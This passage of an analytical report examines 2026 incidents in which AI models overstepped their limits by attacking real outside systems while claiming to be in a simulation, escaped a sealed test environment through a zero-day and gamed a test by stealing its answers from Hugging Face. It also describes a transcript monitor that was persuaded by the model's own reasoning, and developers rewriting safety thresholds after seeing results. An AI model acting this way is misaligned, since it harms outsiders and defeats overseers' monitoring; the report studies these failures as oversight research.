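By August 31, Anthropic was calling the July intrusions both a security failure and an alignment failure, though it still thought the false statement about internet access had contributed. Its full reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, found two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's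 beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Testing what the models had written

According to the July explanation, Mythos 5 attacked real systems because misleading evidence led it to make an honest mistake. If so, the same evidence should mislead anyone in its position, and better evidence should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic tested both predictions.

For the first, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from other computers during the run. Each copy saw one output, without any earlier context, and judged whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% of the outputs as real. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%.

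One could object that the copies lacked a relevant fact. The original model had been told that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt that anything it saw was real. But this reason should have weakened as evidence accumulated. Suppose the prompt leaves a model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, so the odds of a real internet are 1 to 99, and each realistic output is four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After *k* independent outputs,

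odds that the internet is real = (1/99) × 4^*k*.

The probability is about 4% after one output, 39% after three and 91% after five. In practice, the evidence would add up more slowly, because a single elaborate simulation could account for many outputs. Still, mostly realistic evidence should not have increased the model's confidence that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic paused the recorded Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% a few hundred steps later and was near zero when the model published the package.

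Anthropic tested the second part of the prediction by *resampling*, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, changing something it has just seen, and checking whether it acts differently. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, researchers gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead at much the same rate, roughly 45%, with or without those signs.

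This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because the model's stated view changed but its behaviour did not. A cautious agent would stop at a serious chance of harming a stranger, but Mythos 5 had to be almost certain. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

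A reminder to stay within the exercise became less effective after a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continues on a course largely because it has already started.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It usually answered that the company was real, which was correct, and that it had permission to attack it, which was wrong. It had hardly checked either. When shown a record that the business had existed for years, the model still acted against the company in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, most of it harmless reading, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero.

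The research model's decision to stop on its own was July's one encouraging example. In reruns of up to ten actions from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic points out that small chances can add up. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Either way, the original outcome was probably lucky, which makes it weak evidence that newer models behave better.

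Some of the results supported the July view. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty if the environment failed, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped it. Better-built tests would probably have prevented both intrusions.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, using a method from its work on unspoken suspicion to turn that activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated during 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. In a simpler test, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, rising to 27% when the question was presented as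 a private note that its operators would not read. The reruns would support the charge of recklessness even without these results. The results matter more to the harder question of whether the model was being honest, which Anthropic left unresolved.

### Replaying the situation in simulation

Four intrusions are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. An automated tester simulated the rest of the world. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Of Mythos 5's 150 runs, 82% were severely harmful. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

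Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value. The automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models meet such impossible tasks in real use. In every severely harmful run, the model had also correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models may simply have noticed clumsy details, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them.

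The comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves, because all of them faced the same kind of tester. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and even when they did conclude this, they were less likely to do severe harm. The second difference suggests that finding the scene more convincing does not fully explain their improvement.

The intrusions raise the same question as the blackmail tests, which is whether a model's belief that it is in a simulation should excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) answer it for UK AISI's incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated repeats of that test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They recommend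 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. The July intrusions are a good argument for this rule, since the models that wrote that they were in a simulation were wrong.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it found warnings that people had set aside. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation seen between earlier training runs, and staff found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point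 scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic also disclosed that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers make the same judgements about test results, but mistakes about training tasks could affect the model itself.

### Both verdicts against the four checks

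The July verdict does worst on equal treatment. Anthropic blamed the harness for the attacks but credited the research model for stopping, although both happened in the same kind of faulty harness. In September it tested the good outcome as well as the bad ones and found that the good one rarely recurred. It still treated the cases unequally by giving the Opus 4.6 intrusion only a preliminary assessment. Anthropic said it had found that case late and that it involved an early version of an older model.

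Neither verdict followed a rule that Anthropic had set before the intrusions for separating harness failures from alignment failures. In July it conceded that the distinction was not perfectly sharp. The September verdict has somewhat better support, because earlier system cards had described both faults. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic chose its experiments after seeing the intrusions, and it describes its final ratings of each transcript as subjective. As with the follow-up on shutdown resistance, that timing matters less where the results could have contradicted the verdict.

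Anthropic disclosed the failures in both verdicts. Its July post included the facts that counted most against its conclusion, and in September it quoted its earlier position, explained what was wrong with it, and released the Mythos 5 transcript. In July it had withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, which is reasonable but makes the verdicts on those models harder to check.

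An outsider could not have applied the July reasoning independently, because it depended on what the models believed, and the only evidence of that was what they had written. The September experiments can in principle be repeated, but few outsiders can rerun Mythos 5, and fewer can examine its internal activity. The British researchers had access to the model and found that it gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. That finding is the closest to outside confirmation, though it comes from a different incident.

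Anthropic's figures only partly support its claim that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other released models across the simulated tests. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in the hacking exercise. But in a test of whether models would try to leave a restricted environment during ordinary coding work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, at 70% compared with 59% for Mythos 5. In another test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, every released model scored zero.

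### What the September verdict still sets aside

Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible for the worst actions but less convincing for the underlying habit of crossing boundaries, because the coding test did not involve hacking and Anthropic itself concluded from it that the behaviour is not unique to cybersecurity. The coding tasks were impossible without crossing a boundary, so the result's relevance to ordinary use depends on how often real users set such tasks, which Anthropic does not know. UK AISI argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the problem matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. The newer models are more reassuring, as Opus 5 tried to leave its environment in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

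Anthropic also points out that the models ran without the safeguards included in its generally available products. It later tested several of these safeguards on the recorded transcripts. The classifiers that protect Fable 5 would have blocked all three main intrusions. A second safeguard, which checks each action in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

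These results are useful evidence about Anthropic's products, but they do not bear on whether the models were misaligned. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI explains that it switches safeguards off to measure what a model attempts when nothing intervenes. Anthropic's invited partners also use Mythos 5, the model with the worst record in the hacking exercise, without safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged the partners' unsafeguarded use in August, when it said it was preparing separate rules for them.

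A third safeguard is a Claude model that reads transcripts of Anthropic's internal work after the fact to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. This was much the same mistake as in Anthropic's July analysis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The company says it is making the monitor harder to persuade, and that its new live monitors, built after the intrusions, catch this behaviour reliably.

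Anthropic stresses that it found no new kind of misalignment, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The last two findings make the intrusions less alarming. The first is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had seen both faults before and its pre-release testing still had not shown that they could be this severe. It has since added the simulated exercises to that testing.

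These four cases still lack an independent verdict. In September Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. By early December METR appears to have published no findings on the Anthropic intrusions, whereas its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, came out about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. METR's other work on Anthropic that autumn covered different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

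Anthropic has also promised a regular process for publishing, outside system cards, what it learns about its models, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". The September report does not give those criteria. To prevent another verdict like July's, they would need to cover how Anthropic decides what caused a model's actions as well as what it discloses, including what evidence it must have before it attributes those actions to an honest mistake.

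## Threat models and thresholds changed after the result

Anthropic changed its explanation of the 2026 intrusions but kept the rules it judged them by. A developer can instead change the rules after seeing the result. Suppose a company has promised to stop work on any model that can break into a well-defended network, and its newest model breaks into one. If the company then says that "well-defended" meant a network with security staff on duty day and night, it has kept its promise under that definition, though nothing about the model or the break-in has changed.

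Changing a threat model or threshold after a result is sometimes right. Companies write safety frameworks before they build the models the frameworks govern, and some of the wording turns out to be wrong. But a company that rewrites a rule after seeing a result knows which wording would keep that result from counting as a failure.

### The parts of a threat model

A complete threat model specifies the actor (a person or the AI model itself), the actor's initial access, the resources available to it, the harm that counts, and the cases that are excluded.

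The table gives an exact and a vague version of an invented rule about staff who try to steal a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Part | Exact wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any employee or contractor | An insider |
| Access | A login that can run the model but has no permission to copy its weights | Limited access |
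| Resources | Up to $100,000 and three months | Modest resources |
| Harm | A usable copy of the weights leaves the company's machines | A serious breach |
| Exclusions | The 12 administrators of the servers that store the weights | Sophisticated insiders |

If an engineer who is not one of the 12 administrators spends a month and $5,000 stealing a copy of the weights, the company's security has failed under the exact wording. Under the vague wording, the company must first decide whether she was sophisticated, and it already knows that she beat its defences, which makes her look sophisticated. If it always reasons this way, every insider who succeeds will count as sophisticated, and no theft can breach the standard.

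Exact wording lets anyone see where the line falls and object to it before a theft happens. Its drawback is that it treats a thief with $100,001 differently from one with $100,000, though the first is no more dangerous.

### Insiders and Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires ASL-3 protections once the company can no longer rule out that a model has certain dangerous abilities. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of the policy changed which thieves those protections have to stop.

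Anthropic describes both wordings on its policy updates page. Previously, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the most capable staff recruited or coerced by a government. The new footnote excludes all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting without a government. Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in force.

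Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the next day. On his reading, the standard no longer required protection against employees with access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase Anthropic had not explained. He guessed that it might cover a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who can do more than query a model through a tightly restricted interface. He added that excluding these employees also weakens protection against outsiders, because criminal groups often hack an employee and use that person's access.

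According to Greenblatt, Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the two dangers that trigger ASL-3. It said that an amateur who wants a model's help with a biological weapon is unlikely to steal the model first, and that a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job is a risk whether or not anyone steals it. Greenblatt replied that thieves might take the weights for some other reason and spread them, and that a stolen model that can do research could speed up the work of a less careful laboratory. He also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, by which time it may be much more worth stealing.

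An Anthropic employee made the fair point in a related discussion that the company would still treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident. That is reassuring about how Anthropic would respond, but the theft would no longer show that its security had fallen short of the standard.

Greenblatt was most concerned about the timing of the change. If the security Anthropic had ready met only the new standard, the company may have been in breach of the old one before the change. He did not claim that this had happened, and he suggested innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to maintain. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right from the date of the amendment alone, and would also need to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and what security it had in place that day.

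The narrower standard may be sensible for an amateur with a biology textbook. Whether the change was minor depends mostly on how many people the new exclusion covers, a number Anthropic could have published. Greenblatt did not think slightly weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal. He gave the company credit for logging its changes at all, and thought most other developers had worse policies.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

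OpenAI changed the stated meaning of a rule without yet changing its text. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff.

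OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company "recently realized" that the wording of the second requirement was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needs the misalignment safeguards. The card says OpenAI meant to require them only when the High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions.

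The phrase was already in OpenAI's April 2025 text, in the same table row as the requirement but in the column that describes the risk. There, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its technical controls could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The neighbouring column lists the required safeguards without this condition.

The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe enough. This suggests that OpenAI should argue the point in a formal report on its safeguards, not use it as a reason to skip the report. This stricter reading fits the text better than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's is also an honest one. The framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so one could argue that a safeguard is not required when the corresponding risk is absent.

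On the stricter reading, OpenAI almost certainly fell short. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged in the system card that this would not be enough for a safeguards report on internal risks.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. It also applied a different standard of proof to each capability. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, even though it had no definitive evidence. But it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence that the model had it. The model would probably have needed the safeguards if OpenAI had also had to rule out long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had instead required definitive evidence for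 both capabilities, it would not have treated the model as High, and the question of safeguards would not have come up.

The two abilities also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the framework uses a cyberattack as its example of what a model with long-range autonomy could carry out. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it solved none of the harder, multi-stage scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. OpenAI's definition of autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it, which OpenAI's simulated networks did not obviously test.

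*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied, and that the model had gone through its full testing and review process.

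The law is SB 53, which also requires transparency reports and has been in force since January 2026. Large AI developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they have followed it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and may change them later, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines.

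SB 53 therefore makes a developer's voluntary promises enforceable but does little to stop the developer from rewriting them. It doesn't require the developer to make changes before testing a model, or to report how the model would have done under the old version. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as setting a very low floor for this reason. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending its framework a week before the release and giving its reasons.

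In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nolan covered the dispute again in July and mentioned no ruling or fine.

### Hugging Face and the Critical threshold

By July 2026 the argument had moved to Critical, the framework's top level. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting a *zero-day*, a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked whether either model had reached Critical. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

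A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions. The July break-in satisfies some parts of each.

| Part of the threshold | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| **First description** | |
| Develops working zero-day exploits | Yes |
| "Of all severity levels" | Unclear |
| In "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Not shown by one incident |
| Without human intervention | Yes |
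| **Second description** | |
| Devises and carries out a novel attack strategy from start to finish | Arguably |
| Against hardened targets | Depends on what "hardened" means |
| Given only a high-level goal | Yes, since the goal was to solve a test |

The models probably did not meet the first description, or at least one break-in cannot show that they did. The second fits them much more closely. Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, because they had worked unaided over a weekend and chained several zero-days together. But he acknowledged that "all severity levels" was vague, and that OpenAI might say it required a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the label. The company did not answer that question in July, but said it was conducting a thorough review and would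 publish a report.

It was foreseeable, even without a break-in, that the wording would cause trouble. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical threshold extremely high.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, gave a partial answer. It said that OpenAI had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical. Astra had played no part in the break-in, and the post did not name the unreleased model that had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, said that an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The similar scale makes a High rating plausible, but a model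 can be much better at hacking than another of the same size.

It remains unclear whether OpenAI could *rule out* Critical for the research model, which is the standard it used for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and again for Astra. That standard would be hard to meet for a model that had just broken into another company.

OpenAI also said that the safeguards in its public products would probably have prevented the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Those safeguards matter to customers, but they don't affect whether the model meets the threshold, because the framework measures what a model can do when it rarely refuses.

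OpenAI was stricter with Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model as Critical, the first to get that label. The designation brought more scrutiny and work, and OpenAI restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities even though it said this would also block some legitimate security work. A company determined to avoid the label could have argued that the model did not meet the threshold because of the words "all severity levels". OpenAI's September 1 summary of the threshold left those words out, though this may have been only to simplify it for a general audience. If the summary is now the working definition, the threshold is easier to meet, and the framework should include that definition.

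It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. On August 7 it paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, while a significant number of other jobs were still paused. This partial halt satisfies the promise only if OpenAI had by then specified a standard for Critical models. The framework contains no such standard, so OpenAI would have to argue that its August posts supplied one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's public release on September 3, two days after the designation.

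OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it does not seem to have done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new practices as work in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current safeguards. OpenAI appears to have published no new version of the framework by early December.

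The delay may reflect care, and OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for new wording. But it will now rewrite the threshold knowing which models would pass or fail under each possible wording. A version that drops "all severity levels" would be easy to trust, while one that adds, for example, a requirement for several successful break-ins would need a very good explanation.

### Fixing the threat model before the test

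These disputes would have been shorter, and perhaps unnecessary, if the developers had dated the threat model before testing started, published every amendment with a reason, and reported results under both the old and the new rule whenever a rule changed.

The easiest fix is to date the threat model. A system card could state which version the testers used and when they first ran the tests. An outside registry could hold a copy, as registries do for clinical trial plans. Anthropic already lists nine dated versions of its policy, five with a marked-up comparison. OpenAI's framework has a version number, a date and a list of changes, but the company put its February clarification in the system card of the only model that benefited from it.

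An amendment should give the old text, the new text, the reason for the change, and what the developer knew when it made the change. Anthropic has sometimes done this well. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that its new policy would extend the interval to six months. Readers could see that the missed deadline prompted the extension. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, because readers had noticed that it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and it specified which one it meant.

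Other entries are less useful. In May and July 2026, Anthropic revised its thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, each time "to better track the threat model of concern". That is a respectable aim, but readers can't tell from that phrase whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. The second change took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's next risk report covered the situation as of July 15. Anyone comparing that report with the one from February would want to know whether any difference in the conclusions came from the models or from the new wording.

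In the invented office test, a model opened forbidden files in 20 of 200 runs. Suppose the developer changes the rule from "must not open other files" to "must not alter other files", rescores the runs, and then tests its next model. Reporting both models' results under both rules would separate the effect of the rule change from any difference in the models' behavior.

| Model | Opened other files (old rule) | Altered other files (new rule) |
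|---|---|---|
| This year's | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Next year's | 14 of 200 (7%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

A developer that publishes a failure rate of 10% this year under the old rule and 6% next year under the new one appears to have cut failures by 40%. Measured consistently, the rate fell by 30% under the old rule, from 10% to 7%, but rose by half under the new rule, from 4% to 6%. The new rule may well be better, since altering a payroll file is worse than looking at it, but then it is bad news that the next model alters files more often.

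The same practice works for yes-or-no thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic could have written that its security met version 2.2 and said whether it also met version 2.1. OpenAI could have written that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the misalignment safeguards under the meaning OpenAI intended, but that it did need them under the stricter reading and did not have them. OpenAI came fairly close, because it acknowledged both the ambiguity and the weakness of the monitoring in the system card. A developer could stop reporting both results once it had compared one new model with an old one under each rule.

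When a contract is ambiguous, even if nobody acted in bad faith, courts often prefer the reading less favourable to the party who drafted it, since that party could have been clearer. A similar convention would suit safety frameworks. The developer would follow the stricter reading until it published an amendment, and the looser reading would then apply only to models it had not yet tested. This would sometimes force a company to do work it never meant to promise. In February 2026, it would have required a proper safeguards report or a delayed release, which is a substantial but reasonable demand for a model that the company was treating as a serious hacking risk.

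Developers can fix the threat model for a test and still respond when threats change. The people writing rules in 2024 could not have anticipated a model that breaks out of its test to steal the answers, and nobody would want OpenAI to wait for a scheduled revision before responding. A developer can revise a rule later, and in the meantime it can do more than the rule requires. Anthropic made that freedom explicit in April 2026, when it added that it can pause development even if its policy doesn't call for it. Only changes that loosen a rule need to be delayed, so a tighter rule can take effect the same day.

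A revised threat model or threshold can be tighter in some ways and looser in others, which makes the change hard to classify as either. In those cases, the developer can apply both the old and new versions to the models it has already tested.

A developer can also keep its point of comparison fixed as the available tools change. OpenAI rates a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so the rating does not fall when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks compares a model with whatever is available today. A fixed baseline becomes outdated, and eventually almost any model will beat the tools of 2021. Under a separate rule, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the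 change, and it stays more protective than the other company. OpenAI wrote these conditions before it had a competitor to point to, which makes them more credible than a similar argument improvised during a launch.

A more serious objection is that a developer can write a narrow scope from the start, and setting a rule in advance doesn't make it a good one. Anthropic excluded non-universal jailbreaks openly and in advance, but people can still reasonably think the exclusion is too broad. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall below OpenAI's threshold.

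Enforcement may make this problem worse. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under California's law and describes as meeting "baseline legal requirements". The new document uses the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, so its scope is wider than the *Preparedness Framework*'s in that respect. It also repeats the Critical wording for cybersecurity almost exactly, as the top tier of three. But its table of tiers omits the promise to halt development, which remains in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI may have ordinary administrative reasons for separating legal duties from voluntary ones, but the separation leaves its most demanding promise in the document that is easier to change.

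A fixed scope at least lets critics object before a failure occurs, when the developer has less to lose by conceding. Greenblatt could object to the insider exclusion within days because Anthropic had published it. Developers should also estimate the size of an exclusion, for instance by stating how many employees or what kinds of attack it covers, so that critics can judge whether it is too broad. Legislators could go further and set a minimum scope, as SB 53 does for the harms that count but not for the thresholds.

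Finally, developers may design models to fit a fixed rule. OpenAI gives a model a High rating only if it has strong results on all three of its hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, stayed below the threshold because it was not consistent enough. A developer that wanted to avoid a High rating would know which ability to leave unimproved, though there is no sign that OpenAI held GPT-5.2-Codex back on purpose.

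Part of the solution is to publish the threat model but keep the test questions private, so that a developer's training staff cannot aim for a score just below the threshold. The other part is to let evaluators use some judgement, but only to be more cautious. OpenAI did this when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though it regarded passing the three benchmarks as insufficient proof. If evaluators can also raise the rating of a model that narrowly fails one benchmark, the developer gains much less from the near miss.

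## Declaring exclusions in advance, as clinical trials do

A dated threat model defines which cases a test covers, but testers must still decide what to do with runs that go wrong partway. Medical researchers face a similar decision when patients in a trial move away, stop taking their pills, or die before a treatment could have helped them. In the late 1970s, disputes over two trials showed that leaving such patients out, though it can seem sensible, can make a doubtful treatment look effective. Trial researchers now follow rules about exclusions that AI testers could adapt.

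### Two trials with missing patients

Surgeons can clear a narrowed carotid artery, which supplies the brain, to try to prevent a stroke. In one trial of the operation, doctors randomly assigned 94 patients to surgery and 73 to medical treatment alone. One analysis covered only the 151 patients who left hospital alive and without a stroke, since only they were available for long-term follow-up. In a 1979 article, *Controversy in counting and attributing events in clinical trials*, David Sackett and Michael Gent gave the results for those patients and for all 167. The table shows how many patients had a stroke, died, or had another brief "mini-stroke".

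| Patients counted | Surgery | Medical treatment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who left hospital without a stroke | 43 of 79 (54%) | 53 of 72 (74%) | 0.02 |
| Everyone assigned | 58 of 94 (62%) | 54 of 73 (74%) | 0.09 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two treatments work equally well, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Surgery meets that threshold only if the analysis leaves out the 16 patients who had a stroke or died in hospital, 15 of whom were in the surgery group. The operation can cause a stroke, so that analysis left out many of the patients surgery may have harmed.

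The Anturane Reinfarction Trial tested sulfinpyrazone, a gout drug that also affects the blood cells involved in clotting. Its manufacturer, Ciba-Geigy, enrolled more than 1,500 people about a month after a heart attack and gave them either the drug or a placebo. Schulz and Grimes (2002) report that the investigators first announced a 32% reduction in the rate of cardiac deaths.

That figure left out two groups of deaths. Following the trial's protocol, the investigators did not count patients who died within seven days of starting treatment or more than seven days after stopping it, because the drug could not have been working then. They also removed some patients after death, on the grounds that these patients had not taken their medicine or should never have joined the trial. The protocol did not provide for these removals. *Data Quality* (Temple, 2018), a slide presentation by one of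 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials who reviewed the trial, shows how the counts change as the missing deaths are added back.

| Cardiac deaths counted | Placebo | Sulfinpyrazone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| Plus patients removed after death | 63 | 51 | above 0.2 |
| Plus deaths under the seven-day rule | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

The seven-day rule removed 33 deaths but hardly affected the comparison, because those deaths were split between the two groups in roughly the same proportion as the remaining deaths. The late removals involved only nine deaths, but eight of them were in the drug group. Putting those nine back cuts the apparent reduction in the number of deaths from 31% to 19%.

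Temple calls the late removals "to be blunt, ridiculous". Investigators had found unused medicine in dead patients' rooms, for example, but nobody searches the rooms of patients who are doing well. Enrolment errors are also more likely to be found when someone examines a patient's file after a death. According to Schulz and Grimes, the FDA found placebo patients whom the investigators could have excluded on similar grounds but had not. Rereading only the failed transcripts in an AI test creates the same problem.

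The investigators argued that counting people who never took a drug, or were never suitable for it, dilutes its real effect. They had a point, since a drug can't help people who don't take it. But patients who neglect their medicine also differ from other patients in other ways. Temple cites an earlier heart trial, the Coronary Drug Project, in which people who took their pills reliably were more likely to survive, even if the pills were placebos. Excluding unreliable patients therefore removes people who were more likely to die anyway.

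Temple also found problems with how the investigators had classified deaths. Their most striking claim was that sulfinpyrazone prevented sudden death in the first six months, with six such deaths on the drug and 24 on placebo. After Temple rechecked about half of all the deaths, the count was 11 on the drug and 18 on placebo. In two nearly identical cases, a patient had a second heart attack, seemed to recover, and died about three weeks later. The investigators attributed the death of the patient on the drug to the heart attack, but classified the death of the patient on placebo as sudden. Temple did the recheck alone and knew who had received the drug, so his count is not reliable either. He used it only to show that the classification was too unstable to support the claim. An advisory committee had recommended approving the drug, but the FDA refused in April 1980.

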